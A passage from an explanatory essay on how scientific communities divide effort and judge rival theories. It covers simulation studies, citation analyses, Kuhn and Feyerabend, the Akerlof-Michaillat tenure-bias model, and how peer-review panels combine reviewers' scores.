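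Wu compared two communities of a hundred simulated scientists. In one, scientists who looked at their contacts' work copied the best approach they could see. In the other, they copied a randomly chosen contact who was doing better than they were. The first community improved faster but ended with worse results, because its members quickly settled on the approach that looked best at the time. The second community explored variations on several decent approaches before agreeing on one.

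The second community finished higher in every setting where its members worked alone for some rounds between rounds of copying. When they copied in every round, the advantage was less reliable because people abandoned promising approaches before these could develop. The second community also kept most of its accuracy as its members gained more contacts, whereas the community that copied the best did worse. Since Rosenstock and colleagues doubted that anyone could sensibly restrict communication between scientists, the second community's approach may be an easier way to get a similar benefit.

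A mixed community still leaves an incentive to free-ride. The scientists who copied the best did better in the early rounds, and everybody ended up with the same approach, so those whose less greedy choices had kept the search open gained nothing extra.

Everyone in Wu's model agrees on how good an approach is. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, gave their simulated scientists different standards, just as some climate researchers may want global averages and others regional forecasts. These communities did best when their members communicated constantly and reported every approach they had tried, including those they thought worthless, because a colleague might find them valuable. Zollman's simulations seemed to support the opposite advice. But Michelini and Osorio counted a community as successful if its members were satisfied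 by their own standards, so their result doesn't apply to a dispute in which only one side can be right.

### When apparent success misleads

In all these landscapes, a scientist who tries an approach learns exactly how good it is. Huang, in *Landscapes and Bandits*, added random error to these measurements and found that it often helped, because it led scientists to try approaches they would otherwise have ignored. Random error favours no particular approach, but scientists judge a theory by how well it fits the data they have, and this tends to make a theory built from those data look better than it is.

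*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) reports 2,301 simulations, each with 20 to 200 scientists exploring a world of three to eight variables. The variables followed a pattern in some regions of this world and were only noise elsewhere. Each scientist chose which combinations of variables to test and built a theory, represented by a small neural network, a program that learns to predict values from examples. Over 300 rounds, the scientists ran a total of 2,500 experiments, exchanged data, and copied parts of one another's theories.

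Louis and Dubova measured each theory's success in two ways. Perceived success was how well it fitted the data its owner had collected, the only measure scientists in the model could see. Actual success was how well it predicted fresh data from the region its owner's community studied. They also varied the strength of success bias, the tendency to replace parts of weak-looking theories with parts of strong-looking ones. With no success bias, scientists copied more or less at random.

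Theories seemed more successful than they were even when nobody copied anyone. The gap between perceived and actual success grew steeply with the number of variables, because actual success fell while perceived success hardly changed. A strong success bias widened the gap further.

In the simulations, success bias had almost no effect on the average theory. Its correlation with average actual success was −0.05, which accounts for about 0.3 per cent of the variation. It had a large effect on the extremes, improving the worst quarter of theories (a correlation of 0.36) and worsening the best quarter (−0.57). The median error of the worst quarter was 168 per cent in unbiased communities and 114 per cent in strongly biased ones. For the best quarter, it was 68 per cent in unbiased communities and 88 per cent in biased ones, even when the biased communities were good at telling whose theories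 were sound. These errors are large, so the simulated communities are at an early stage of understanding, when most theories are still poor.

The search narrowed because everyone with a weak theory copied from the same few people. Within a community studying the same phenomena, scientists' predictions were almost four times as far apart under weak success bias as under strong. Copying removed the worst theories, but also variety that might have produced a better one. Louis and Dubova can be confident that success bias caused the changes in the theories because they set its strength at random in each run. The evidence that lost variety was the reason is weaker, since they did not manipulate variety separately.

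Overfitting made matters worse. A theory overfits when it is flexible enough to match accidents in the data as well as the real pattern, so it fits old observations well but predicts new ones badly. Larger neural networks overfitted more, and at the largest size the scientists whom others copied most were no better than average. Overfitting does little damage in a community without success bias, but in a biased one people converge on the overfitted theories because they look so successful.

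Louis and Dubova then had a program adjust the community's habits to maximize perceived success. In all six worlds they tried, this produced a strong success bias and the largest networks. The resulting communities ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success but the 32nd for actual success, compared with communities whose habits were set at random. A funder who rewarded researchers for how successful their theories looked might push a field in the same direction.

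The comparison with real science is less persuasive. Copying in the optimised communities was about as unequal as citations are in five real fields. On a scale where 1 means that one person gets everything, it scored 0.69, compared with 0.63 for genetics and 0.80 for astrophysics. But Louis and Dubova acknowledge that citations would be unequal anyway, because older papers have had longer to collect them and fields have different citation habits. The simulated scientists also hold only one theory at a time, and everyone in a given run copies in the same way.

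Whether success bias is harmful depends on what a field needs. If a single excellent theory is worth more than many adequate ones, losing the best quarter is a large loss to accept for improving the worst. Louis and Dubova think this is true of science in general. It is less obviously true of a field such as drug safety, where one bad theory can kill people and preventing that may be worth losing some excellent theories.

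### What publication records reveal

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015) studied how scientists divide their effort in practice. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, they analysed more than six million abstracts in biomedicine and chemistry and built a network of the chemicals that papers mentioned together. They classified each new paper by whether it introduced a new chemical, connected two known chemicals for the first time, or repeated an existing connection. More than 60 per cent of papers made no new connection, and the mix of strategies stayed stable over the decades.

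Innovative papers were more likely to become highly cited, but Foster and colleagues estimated that the extra reward did not make up for the greater risk of failing to publish. A scientist who wanted a steady career would therefore avoid such work. Foster and colleagues also found that winners of scientific prizes had taken this risk more often, which suggests that some people accept poor odds for a chance at exceptional recognition. This resembles the nine-and-one split in the ten-scientist example, where credit draws one scientist away from the established approach, which is too few.

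The study's weak point is its failure rate, which researchers have to infer because a database of published papers doesn't contain the projects that failed. Also, a paper on a known connection between two chemicals can be unconventional if it tests the connection with a new method or shows that the connection was wrong.

To test whether larger fields explore more, Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 fields. They found that citations became more concentrated as a field grew. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers drew 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published about 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year as fields grew. Chu and Evans suggest that readers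 who cannot keep up turn to papers that are already well known, and that new ideas arrive too quickly for any of them to gain a following.

By Kitcher's formula, a larger community should divide its effort more evenly, because each extra person on the favoured approach adds less than the last. Chu and Evans's results suggest that larger fields divide their effort less evenly, but citations are an imperfect guide to what scientists work on. A field may also be large because it has found something that works, in which case we should expect its list of classics to be stable. Chu and Evans also found fewer "disruptive" papers in larger fields, meaning papers that later authors cite without citing the earlier work they built on. That measure falls automatically if reference lists get longer, since a longer list is more likely to include the earlier work.

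Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far scientists move from their earlier work by comparing the journals a paper cites with those its authors had cited in recent years. They did this for nearly 26 million papers, and also examined patents. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4 per cent were among the top 5 per cent by citations, compared with 2.2 per cent of those furthest away. This penalty for changing direction appeared in almost every field and has grown over the past five decades.

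Scientists may change direction because their earlier work was going badly, which would make the comparison unfair. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that scientists did not choose. Some had relied on someone else's paper that was later retracted, and others turned to COVID-19 when the pandemic began. They faced a penalty too, which makes it less likely that weaker scientists explain the result. The newcomers may still have done worse research, or readers in the new field may have ignored good research by people they didn't know. The study also measures distance from a scientist's own past work, not novelty. Someone who moves into a crowded, fashionable field has made a large pivot but may be doing entirely conventional work.

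A small disadvantage at each submission can add up over a career. In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated academic careers with language models acting as researchers, referees and funders. Conferences accepted 29.8 per cent of papers from researchers who moved to distant topics, 37.2 per cent from those who explored nearby topics and 39.2 per cent from those who kept to their existing topics. After ten years, 41 per cent of the distant explorers were still active, compared with about 53 per cent of the others. Communities with many distant explorers started out more varied but later became less so, because their explorers ran out of money. These rates depend on how language models judge papers, so they aren't estimates of what human referees would do.

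A scientist can be penalised for moving to another approach even when the move helps the group, so the penalty doesn't show that too many people move. In the ten-scientist example, when nine people work on the favourite, the next one to leave it lowers her own chance of the prize from 0.089 to 0.075 but raises the group's chance of success from 0.90 to 0.95. Her publication record would reflect only her own loss. To judge whether a field has too few unconventional projects, a funder would need to know what one more would add, but publication records cover only projects that scientists have done and published.

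## Can experts trained in one framework give a rival framework a fair hearing?

Experts can judge a rival framework fairly when the evidence clearly distinguishes it from their own, because opposing schools of scientists still share some standards. When the evidence is weak, their training matters more, and a better theory can disappear because too few established scientists hold it. The simulated scientists described so far mostly did not face this problem, because nearly all of them agreed on what counts as a success.

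In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) called a scientific framework a paradigm, made up of the theories, methods and standards that members of a field learn as a package in training. In ordinary research, which he called normal science, they take the paradigm for granted and use it to solve puzzles. When a rival appears, each side uses its own paradigm to argue for that paradigm, so the arguments are circular. Kuhn thought these arguments could still persuade by showing what research would be like under the new framework, but could not compel anyone who rejected their premises. He concluded that "there is no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community".

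His examples include Newton's theory of gravity. Seventeenth-century reformers had ridiculed the old explanation that a stone falls because its nature drives it towards the centre of the universe, and wanted to explain everything by particles of matter pushing on one another. Newton's gravity acted on distant objects with nothing pushing them, so it looked like a return to the kind of explanation the reformers had rejected. Some of Newton's successors searched for a mechanical cause, and others rejected the theory. By the middle of the eighteenth century, almost everyone had given up the search and accepted attraction as a basic property of matter. A panel of physicists in 1700 could have correctly marked Newton down, by the standards of the day, for not saying what caused gravity.

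Rival frameworks may also solve different problems. Phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than the ores they come from. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory could not explain this, but it explained changes in weight during chemical reactions, a problem phlogiston chemists had hardly tried to solve. A chemist choosing between them had to decide which problem mattered more, and no experiment could settle that.

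### What opposing schools share

Critics accused Kuhn of making the choice between theories "a matter of mob psychology". In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), he replied that scientists on both sides want a theory to be accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful. A consistent theory agrees with other accepted theories as well as with itself. A broad one explains more than the facts it was built to explain, and a fruitful one leads to new findings. He thought these were good reasons for choosing a theory but not a formula, because scientists can disagree about how to apply each one and which matters most when they conflict.

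A fair-minded astronomer in 1560 could have chosen either Copernicus's system or Ptolemy's, because the criteria for judging them conflicted. Copernicus's system, with the Earth circling the Sun, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It was also inconsistent with the accepted physics, which relied on a stationary Earth to explain why stones fall and how pumps work. It was simpler in one way, because it needed only one circle per planet, instead of two, to explain the general pattern of the planets' movements. But it didn't reduce the work of calculating planetary positions, which was what astronomers mostly did.

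Kuhn thought it useful for scientists to disagree about how to weigh the values they share, because then they will not all back the same theory at once. This disagreement is another source of transient diversity. It helps less if the judges on a panel all come from the same school and weigh the values similarly.

Some philosophers think Kuhn conceded too much. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, objects that Kuhn gives no reason to think that following these values leads to the truth. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* criticises the word "values". It argues that people can choose their values freely, and two people can hold opposite values without either being wrong, but someone who prefers an inaccurate theory is making a mistake.

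The philosopher Samir Okasha argued that the shared values could not determine a choice at all. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories X, Y, Z, simplicity ranks them Y, Z, X and scope ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three values favour X over Y, two favour Y over Z, and two favour Z over X, so there is no overall winner. Okasha applied a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no method of combining such rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions at once. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* replies that the problem disappears if, as Kuhn held, scientists' own judgments help settle how the values apply. Arrow's theorem also requires at least three options, so it doesn't apply to a contest between one established theory and one rival.

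The shared values have often been enough to end a dispute once the evidence was strong. French resistance to the wave theory of light collapsed when Augustin Fresnel demonstrated a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow. Siméon Poisson, an opponent of the theory, had worked out that it predicted this spot and had thought the prediction absurd. Neither Lavoisier's chemistry nor his opponents' fitted all the observations, but Kuhn says in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that few of Lavoisier's contemporaries took more than a decade to decide that his fitted better.

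Kuhn also argued that later theories are reliably better at solving puzzles than earlier ones, so an impartial observer could usually tell which came first. But this comparison covers only theories that communities adopted, so it can't show how many better theories they dropped.

### Facts that only a rival theory brings to light

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, Kuhn's colleague at Berkeley, argued in *Against Method* (1975) that some facts that refute an accepted theory can be discovered only with the help of a rival theory. His main example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. The second law of thermodynamics, as nineteenth-century physicists understood it, rules out a device that does nothing except turn heat from its surroundings into motion. A jittering particle does this on a minute scale, so it breaks the law. Showing this directly would have required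 following the particle's path exactly and measuring the tiny amount of heat the liquid lost, which Feyerabend thought impossible.

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown described the jittering of tiny particles suspended in water. It became strong evidence against the strict form of the second law of thermodynamics only after 1905, when Einstein used a rival theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules, to predict how far the particles should drift. Jean Perrin's measurements then agreed with the prediction.

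Feyerabend rejected the rule that a new theory must agree with accepted ones. He thought it protected whichever theory came first, whether or not it was better. If he was right, a community that puts all its effort into one theory may miss evidence against that theory as well as evidence for its rivals. A grant panel that rejects a rival because no known fact requires it may prevent anyone from finding such a fact.

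Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit departed slightly from Newton's predictions decades before Einstein's general relativity explained it. They tried to explain the discrepancy within Newton's theory by supposing an unseen planet, so they could see the anomaly without a rival theory but could not see its importance. This fits Kuhn's view that people steeped in a tradition are the ones who find its weak points, so their stubbornness may do some good, although one example can't show how often this happens.

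### Whether science has become more conservative

Kuhn and Feyerabend wrote mainly about how theories affect judgment. Bedessem (2019), in *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research*, distinguishes this internal source of conservatism from external ones, such as competition for funding.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists regularly fail to think of serious alternatives to their theories, and that today's scientists are probably no better at thinking of them than past scientists were. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber replied that communities might be better at this even if individuals are not, since modern communities are larger and share information faster. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), Stanford answers that three historical changes have made communities worse at thinking of alternatives.

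- **Professional careers.** Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most researchers were amateurs with private means or wealthy patrons. They could ignore their colleagues' opinions of what was worth studying. Professionals depended on those opinions for their living.
- **Grants for specific projects.** Early professionals still chose their own methods. After the Second World War, academic scientists increasingly had to convince a panel, trained in the prevailing theory, before they could start work.
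- **Big science.** Large laboratories put young researchers to work on a senior scientist's programme, and that scientist has to protect the jobs of everyone in the group.

Kuhn believed that new paradigms usually come from people who are young or new to a field, so Stanford particularly emphasises their loss of independence. The median age at which researchers with PhDs won their first main NIH grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Investigators under 40 received more than half of NIH's competitive research awards in 1980 but less than 17 per cent in 2003. In a survey at a Texas cancer centre, 31 per cent of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers said they had felt pressured to prove a mentor's hypothesis even when their own data didn't support it.

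These figures suggest that young scientists have less freedom, but not that science produces fewer new theories. People may win grants later because training takes longer or because the workforce has aged. Stanford also relies on complaints by scientists, but he gives more weight to those of officials who ran the system, because he recognises that any system that rejects most applicants will produce complaints. Raynard Kington, then acting director of NIH, said that the system was good at ruling out bad research but probably discouraged transformative work. Such remarks are evidence of a problem, but they don't show that the problem was smaller in 1850.

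Foster and colleagues found a stable mix of conventional and innovative papers, which is some evidence against a steady decline. But a scientist can link chemicals in new ways without questioning any theory, and the study's records began long after science shifted from amateurs to professionals.

Stanford accepts that modern communities are better at testing and applying theories, and that supporting more unorthodox work would mean funding more failures. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how close current theories are to the truth. Someone who believes those theories are roughly right might see little reason to fund a search for radically different ones. Dellsén argues in *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?* that such a person should still value the search, partly because a serious search that finds no good alternative makes the current theory more credible.

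### A model of biased tenure decisions

A better theory can disappear if judges slightly favour their own school, even when the theory's supporters do better research on average. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) shows this with a model of tenure based on an idea from flour beetle experiments at the University of Chicago in the 1950s and 1960s. Entomologists put two species into jars of flour and expected the one better suited to the conditions to win each time. One species always died out, but not always the same one. Beetles eat the other species' eggs more readily than their own, so whichever species got ahead tended to stay ahead.

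In the model, every tenured scientist holds one of two theories, and nobody knows which is better. Each trains students, who adopt the teacher's theory for life. A randomly chosen tenured scientist then decides whether each student gets tenure. Students denied tenure leave science, and tenured scientists eventually retire.

- **Significance (α)** is the chance that an unbiased evaluator denies tenure to a candidate who holds the better theory.
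- **Power (1 − β)** is the chance that an unbiased evaluator denies tenure to a candidate who holds the worse theory. So β is the chance that such a candidate succeeds.
- **Bias (ε)** is the proportion by which evaluators favour their own side. An evaluator who holds the better theory multiplies both α and β by 1 − ε, and one who holds the worse theory multiplies both by 1 + ε.
- **The better theory's share (σ)** is the fraction of tenured scientists who hold it.

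The terms "power" and "significance" come from statistics, where power is the chance that a test rejects a false hypothesis. Power here is always greater than significance, because scientists who hold the better theory tend to produce better research. The larger the gap, the better the field can tell the theories apart.

Suppose α is 0.4, power is 0.5 and bias is 0.2. An unbiased evaluator would give tenure to 60 per cent of candidates who hold the better theory and 50 per cent of those who hold the worse one. The table shows how bias changes these rates.

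| Who evaluates | Success rate with the better theory | Success rate with the worse theory |
|---|---|---|
| An unbiased evaluator | 60% | 50% |
| A holder of the better theory | 68% | 40% |
| A holder of the worse theory | 52% | 60% |
| Anyone, when 10% of evaluators hold the better theory | 53.6% | 58% |
| Anyone, when 30% of evaluators hold the better theory | 56.8% | 54% |

When only 10% of evaluators hold the better theory, candidates who hold it succeed less often than their rivals. The theory's share of tenured posts then falls, so the next candidates who hold it are even less likely to meet a sympathetic evaluator. When 30% of evaluators hold the theory, candidates who hold it succeed more often than their rivals, and its share grows.

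Akerlof and Michaillat's Proposition 1 gives the general rule.

- If power is at least α + ε/(1 + ε), the better theory eventually prevails, however few scientists hold it at the start.
- If power is lower than that, the result depends on whether the better theory's starting share is above or below a threshold, σ\*. Above it, the better theory prevails. Below it, the worse theory does.

The threshold is

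σ\* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) / (ε(α + β))].

In the example, α + β is 0.9, so the fraction inside the brackets is 0.1/0.18, or 0.556, and σ\* is 0.222. The better theory dies out if fewer than about 22 per cent of tenured scientists hold it at the start. It is certain to win if power is at least 0.4 + 0.2/1.2, or about 0.567. At a power of 0.6, even an evaluator who holds the worse theory gives tenure to 52 per cent of candidates who hold the better theory and 48 per cent of those who share the evaluator's own.

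Without bias, the better theory always wins in this model, and low statistical power only delays its success. The economist Milton Friedman similarly argued in 1953 that a shortage of experiments would slow the elimination of bad economic theories but not prevent it. Akerlof and Michaillat show that his conclusion may not hold if economists prefer colleagues who agree with them.

Akerlof and Michaillat stress that a small bias can make a large difference, but how small depends on the gap between power and significance. In the example, the better theory wins from any starting share unless bias exceeds 0.11. With a bias of 0.15 it needs a starting share above 13 per cent to win, and with a bias of 0.3 it needs more than 31 per cent. If power were only 0.41, a bias just above 0.01 would be enough to create such a threshold. Bias is therefore most dangerous in fields where researchers can hardly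 tell good theories from bad.

### How far to trust the model

In the bandit model, a field gets locked into the worse option when nobody collects evidence on the better one. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, both sides keep doing research, and the better theory disappears because its supporters don't get posts. They give examples from astronomy, medicine and economics, but the argument depends on several assumptions about how scientists behave.

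Kuhn thought that most scientists who resist a new theory can be persuaded, a few at a time, and that only some hold out until they die. The assumption that nobody changes sides nonetheless comes from his account of scientific revolutions, which quotes the physicist Max Planck's claim that a new scientific truth triumphs not by convincing its opponents but because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up". Darwin likewise expected little from experienced naturalists and put his hopes in younger ones. Researchers have tested whether older scientists are slower to accept new theories. In 1978, for example, the philosopher David Hull and two colleagues studied how scientists received Darwin's theory. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) reports that these tests have found little support for the idea.

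The model's slow pace also suggests that real scientists change their minds. If tenured careers last thirty years on average and the field stays the same size, the better theory's share of posts would take about 440 years to rise from 5 to 50 per cent at a power of 0.6, where it is certain to win. At a power of 0.5, a better theory that began with 10 per cent of posts would take about 240 years to fall to 5 per cent. A wider gap between power and significance would speed up these changes. But even if no phlogiston chemist had ever won another post, those already in place would have taken decades to retire. Most chemists accepted Lavoisier's theory sooner than that, so many must have converted.

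Conversion could help a better theory pass the threshold, but it could also hurt, because some of its supporters might abandon it to improve their chances of a job. The model allows for some conversion at the very beginning, since a new theory has to get its first tenured supporters from somewhere. In the example, it needs to win over 22 per cent of the field before the tenure system starts to work in its favour, but the model doesn't explain how it would win them over.

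Power is also unlikely to stay fixed for centuries. Akerlof and Michaillat argue that a rise in power starts a scientific revolution, and they give the power needed as α + ε(1 − 2σ)/(1 + ε(1 − 2σ)). With the example's α and bias, a better theory held by 10 per cent of tenured scientists begins to gain ground once power passes about 0.54. New instruments or larger trials could raise power to that level. In *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, Michaillat welcomes the spread of randomised trials in economics for this reason, but notes that nobody can run experiments on whole countries. If Feyerabend was right, power might also fall as the better theory's supporters disappear, because nobody else would look for the evidence that favours it.

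Power also depends on which evidence judges choose to consider. A field may have decisive evidence and still promote people for other reasons. Akerlof and Michaillat argue that this happened in medicine, where young doctors advanced by showing skill in the accepted treatments. In such a field, more data would do little until the people deciding promotions used it.

The model is easy to solve because it has only two theories, but real disputes often involve several theories, or hybrids that borrow from both sides. A new theory has better prospects if established scientists are divided among several others, because no single school then makes most of the decisions. Many scientists also do work that both sides can use, which gives evaluators little reason for bias. The assumption that evaluators are biased is easier to defend, because in a 1977 experiment by Michael Mahoney, referees gave higher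 marks to a paper's methods when its results agreed with their presumed theoretical views.

Some of the simplifications make little difference. Akerlof and Michaillat found that the worse theory could still win even if a committee made each decision, or if supporters of the better theory were more biased or trained more students than their rivals. Their earlier version, *Beetles* (2017), considers an established side that is much more biased than the newcomers. If its bias is large enough, a new theory with very few supporters will fail even when the evidence separates the two theories perfectly.

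Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that a field recruits only its own students. If scientists from neighbouring fields can enter with their existing posts and grants, a theory may survive without the approval of the field's own committees.

### What happens to a field when a leading scientist dies

Azoulay and colleagues studied what happens to a subfield when one of its leaders dies early. Of nearly 13,000 elite life scientists in the United States, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. The researchers used each scientist's recent papers to define a set of narrow subfields, which they mapped using keywords, titles and abstracts instead of citations. They compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive. The two groups followed similar trends until the deaths, so the deaths probably caused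 the later differences.

After a star died, the number of papers by the star's collaborators fell 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose 8.6 per cent. NIH grants followed the same pattern. Most of the additional papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's established competitors. They mostly worked on the subfield's central topics, but drew on newer research from elsewhere and usually didn't build on the star's work. The number of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent of biomedical research rose about 38 per cent, while the number in the least-cited quarter hardly changed.

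These results support a weaker version of Planck's remark. Newcomers brought in fresh ideas after a leader's death, but the evidence suggests they did not overturn the subfield's existing theories. Planck was probably thinking of revolutions like quantum mechanics, while the study covers ordinary progress in a field without such an upheaval. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. The deaths of older stars had a small and uncertain effect, perhaps because outsiders already expected them to retire.

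Akerlof and Michaillat cite an earlier version of this study as possible evidence of bias towards one's own school. But few of the stars were in a position to exclude anyone. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant panels and three edited journals. The increase in outside papers was largest after the deaths of the most eminent scientists, and Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge them. This kind of deterrence would not appear in records of formal rejections, because the work is never submitted.

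The study also does not show that star scientists hold science back overall. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their papers in the subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. A leader who keeps a young subfield focused may also help it develop. The study covers only the life sciences, and outsiders may find it harder to enter a field that depends on a few expensive machines.

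Some subfields stayed closed to outsiders after their star died. In the subfields of the more eminent stars, papers by outsiders rose by about 14 per cent where few or none of the star's collaborators had recently served on NIH grant panels. Where more of them had served, such papers fell by about 7 per cent, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest rise. Azoulay and colleagues caution that the two groups of subfields may differ in other ways, so they don't treat this as proof that the collaborators kept outsiders out.

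## What is lost when several judges' verdicts are combined?

Combining several judges' verdicts cancels much of the error in each, but it also discards the record of who disagreed and how strongly. A divisive proposal can therefore lose to one that nobody dislikes, which matters if its supporters know something their colleagues don't. In the best test so far, on papers that a computer-science conference had rejected, knowing that a paper had a lone enthusiastic supporter did not clearly improve predictions of later citations based on the panel's mean score.

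Akerlof and Michaillat's main model has a single evaluator, but grant panels and journals usually combine several opinions, and the result depends partly on the rule they use.

### How the rule picks the winner

Suppose five reviewers score two proposals out of ten. All five give Proposal A a 7. Proposal B gets 10, 10, 6, 4 and 4.

| Rule | Proposal A | Proposal B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest panel mean | 7 | 6.8 | A |
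| Highest median (the middle score) | 7 | 6 | A |
| Most reviewers must give at least 7 | 5 of 5 do | 2 of 5 do | A |
| Four of five must give at least 5 | 5 of 5 do | 3 of 5 do | A |
| Highest single score | 7 | 10 | B |

Proposal B would have won on the panel mean if one of its critics had given it a 6 instead of a 4. A golden ticket works much like the last rule, because a proposal needs only one enthusiast to win.

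Averaging becomes harsher on divisive proposals as money gets scarcer. Suppose a funder scores proposals from 1 to 9 and can afford only those that average at least 8. If four reviewers give a proposal 9 and the fifth gives it 3, the average is 7.8 and the proposal misses the cutoff. If four reviewers give a proposal 7, a 9 from the fifth raises the average only to 7.4. Because winning scores lie near the top of the scale, one reviewer can lower a high average much more than raise it, so a panel that averages its scores can behave like one that requires near-unanimous support.

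A stricter rule keeps out more bad ideas, but also more good ones. Suppose five reviewers judge independently, and each approves 70 per cent of sound ideas and 30 per cent of unsound ones.

| Approvals needed | Sound ideas that pass | Unsound ideas that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 2 of 5 | 97% | 47% |
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 53% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 0.2% |

If ten ideas in a hundred are sound, a majority rule passes about eight sound ideas and fifteen unsound ones. A rule requiring four approvals passes about five sound ideas and three unsound ones. The stricter rule makes the verdict more informative, but the community loses almost half of its sound ideas.

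A stricter approval rule also magnifies bias, even if each reviewer's judgments stay the same. Suppose reviewers are a little warier of new ideas and approve a sound one only half the time. Under a majority rule, the new idea passes 50 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for an equally sound familiar idea. If four reviewers must approve, the figures fall to 19 and 53 per cent. The familiar idea was 1.7 times as likely to pass as the new one, and is now 2.8 times as likely.

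### When more judges help

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group judges better than its members. His jury theorem applies to questions with a right answer. If the judges are right more than half the time on average, and their errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, then a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty.

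If five independent judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that all five are right is 16.8 per cent, that exactly four are right 36.0 per cent, and that exactly three are right 30.9 per cent. The majority is therefore right about 84 per cent of the time. The table compares this with cases where one of the theorem's conditions fails.

| Number of judges | Independent, each right 70% of the time | All reach the same verdict in half of cases | All always reach the same verdict | Independent, each right 40% of the time |
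|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% | 70% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% | 70% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% | 70% | 25% |
| 25 | 98% | 84% | 70% | 15% |

In the third column, the judges' shared training leads them all to the same verdict half the time, and their errors are independent the rest of the time. Even an infinite panel would then be right only 85 per cent of the time. If the judges always err together, 25 are no better than one. The last column describes ideas that seem wrong to the judges because of their training, as Newton's gravity seemed to many physicists in 1700. For such ideas, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

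Adding judges therefore reduces random error but leaves shared error untouched, which is why agreement alone proves so little.

### Opening review to everyone

In *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025) use Condorcet's theorem to argue that journals should stop choosing referees. Authors would post their papers online, as physicists and mathematicians already do, and anyone could score and review them. Each paper would get more reviews for the same total effort, because reviews are now wasted when a journal rejects a paper and the next journal starts again. If each reviewer is right 70 per cent of the time, moving from three reviewers to five raises the majority's accuracy from 78 to 84 per cent.

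Defenders of journals can't easily reject the theorem's conditions other than independence. Arvan and colleagues point out that if referees did no better than chance, or had no common idea of a good paper, journals' verdicts would be worthless too. They accept that an open system would have to ensure independence.

They also prove two theorems. In one, each reviewer gives a score equal to the paper's quality plus a random error. Averaging n scores divides the variance of that error by n, so a larger panel is less likely to rank two papers in the wrong order. In the other, reviewers judge many features of a paper, such as how widely it generalises from its evidence, and each reviewer's bias distorts their view of the ideal combination of features. If the biases are equally likely in every direction, they cancel out as reviewers are added.

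Several objections concern the crowd itself.

- **Organised campaigns could distort the scores.** Arvan and colleagues would publish the average among recognised experts beside the average among everyone, as the film-review site Rotten Tomatoes does with critics and audiences. A large gap would warn readers to judge the paper for themselves.
- **Referees chosen by editors may be better judges.** Arvan and colleagues reply that referees often barely agree with one another, which limits how accurate they can be. But this doesn't show that outsiders are as good. Three referees who are each right 80 per cent of the time reach a correct majority in 90 per cent of cases, and it would take seventeen reviewers who are right 65 per cent of the time to match them. Arvan and colleagues concede that a plain average would fail in such a case, and that reviewers' scores would need weights based on their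 competence.
- **Reviewers who read earlier reviews may copy them.** Arvan and colleagues cite experiments in which academics forecast whether published findings would replicate. Those who could follow one another's bets in a market did at least as well as those who answered a private survey. A replication soon gives a definite answer, though, while the value of a new theory may stay unclear for decades.

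A large crowd would include people from other disciplines who don't share a field's assumptions, which might reduce errors the field shares, but the theorems don't guarantee this. In the theorem about scores, a paper's quality is defined as the average score reviewers would give it. If most of the community undervalues a new framework, a larger crowd will measure that low opinion more precisely. Averaging also doesn't cancel biases that mostly lean one way.

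Unfamiliar papers might also attract few reviewers. Arvan and colleagues expect people to review highly rated papers more often, so the average number of reviews could rise while some papers received none. Their main success story is "An Exceptionally Simple Theory of Everything", which Garrett Lisi, a physicist without an academic post, posted in 2007. Physicists discussed it on blogs and in other papers and agreed that it was flawed. This shows that open discussion can catch an outsider's wrong idea, but it doesn't show that open discussion can recognise a correct one.

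### Why reviewers of the same proposal disagree

The jury theorems treat disagreement as random error. If reviewers disagreed mainly because some are habitually harsh and others lenient, a funder could correct for it. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, using 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, 89,284 of them in the main analysis. On a scale of 1 to 7, review scores differed from the mean score for the same application by an average of 0.57 points.

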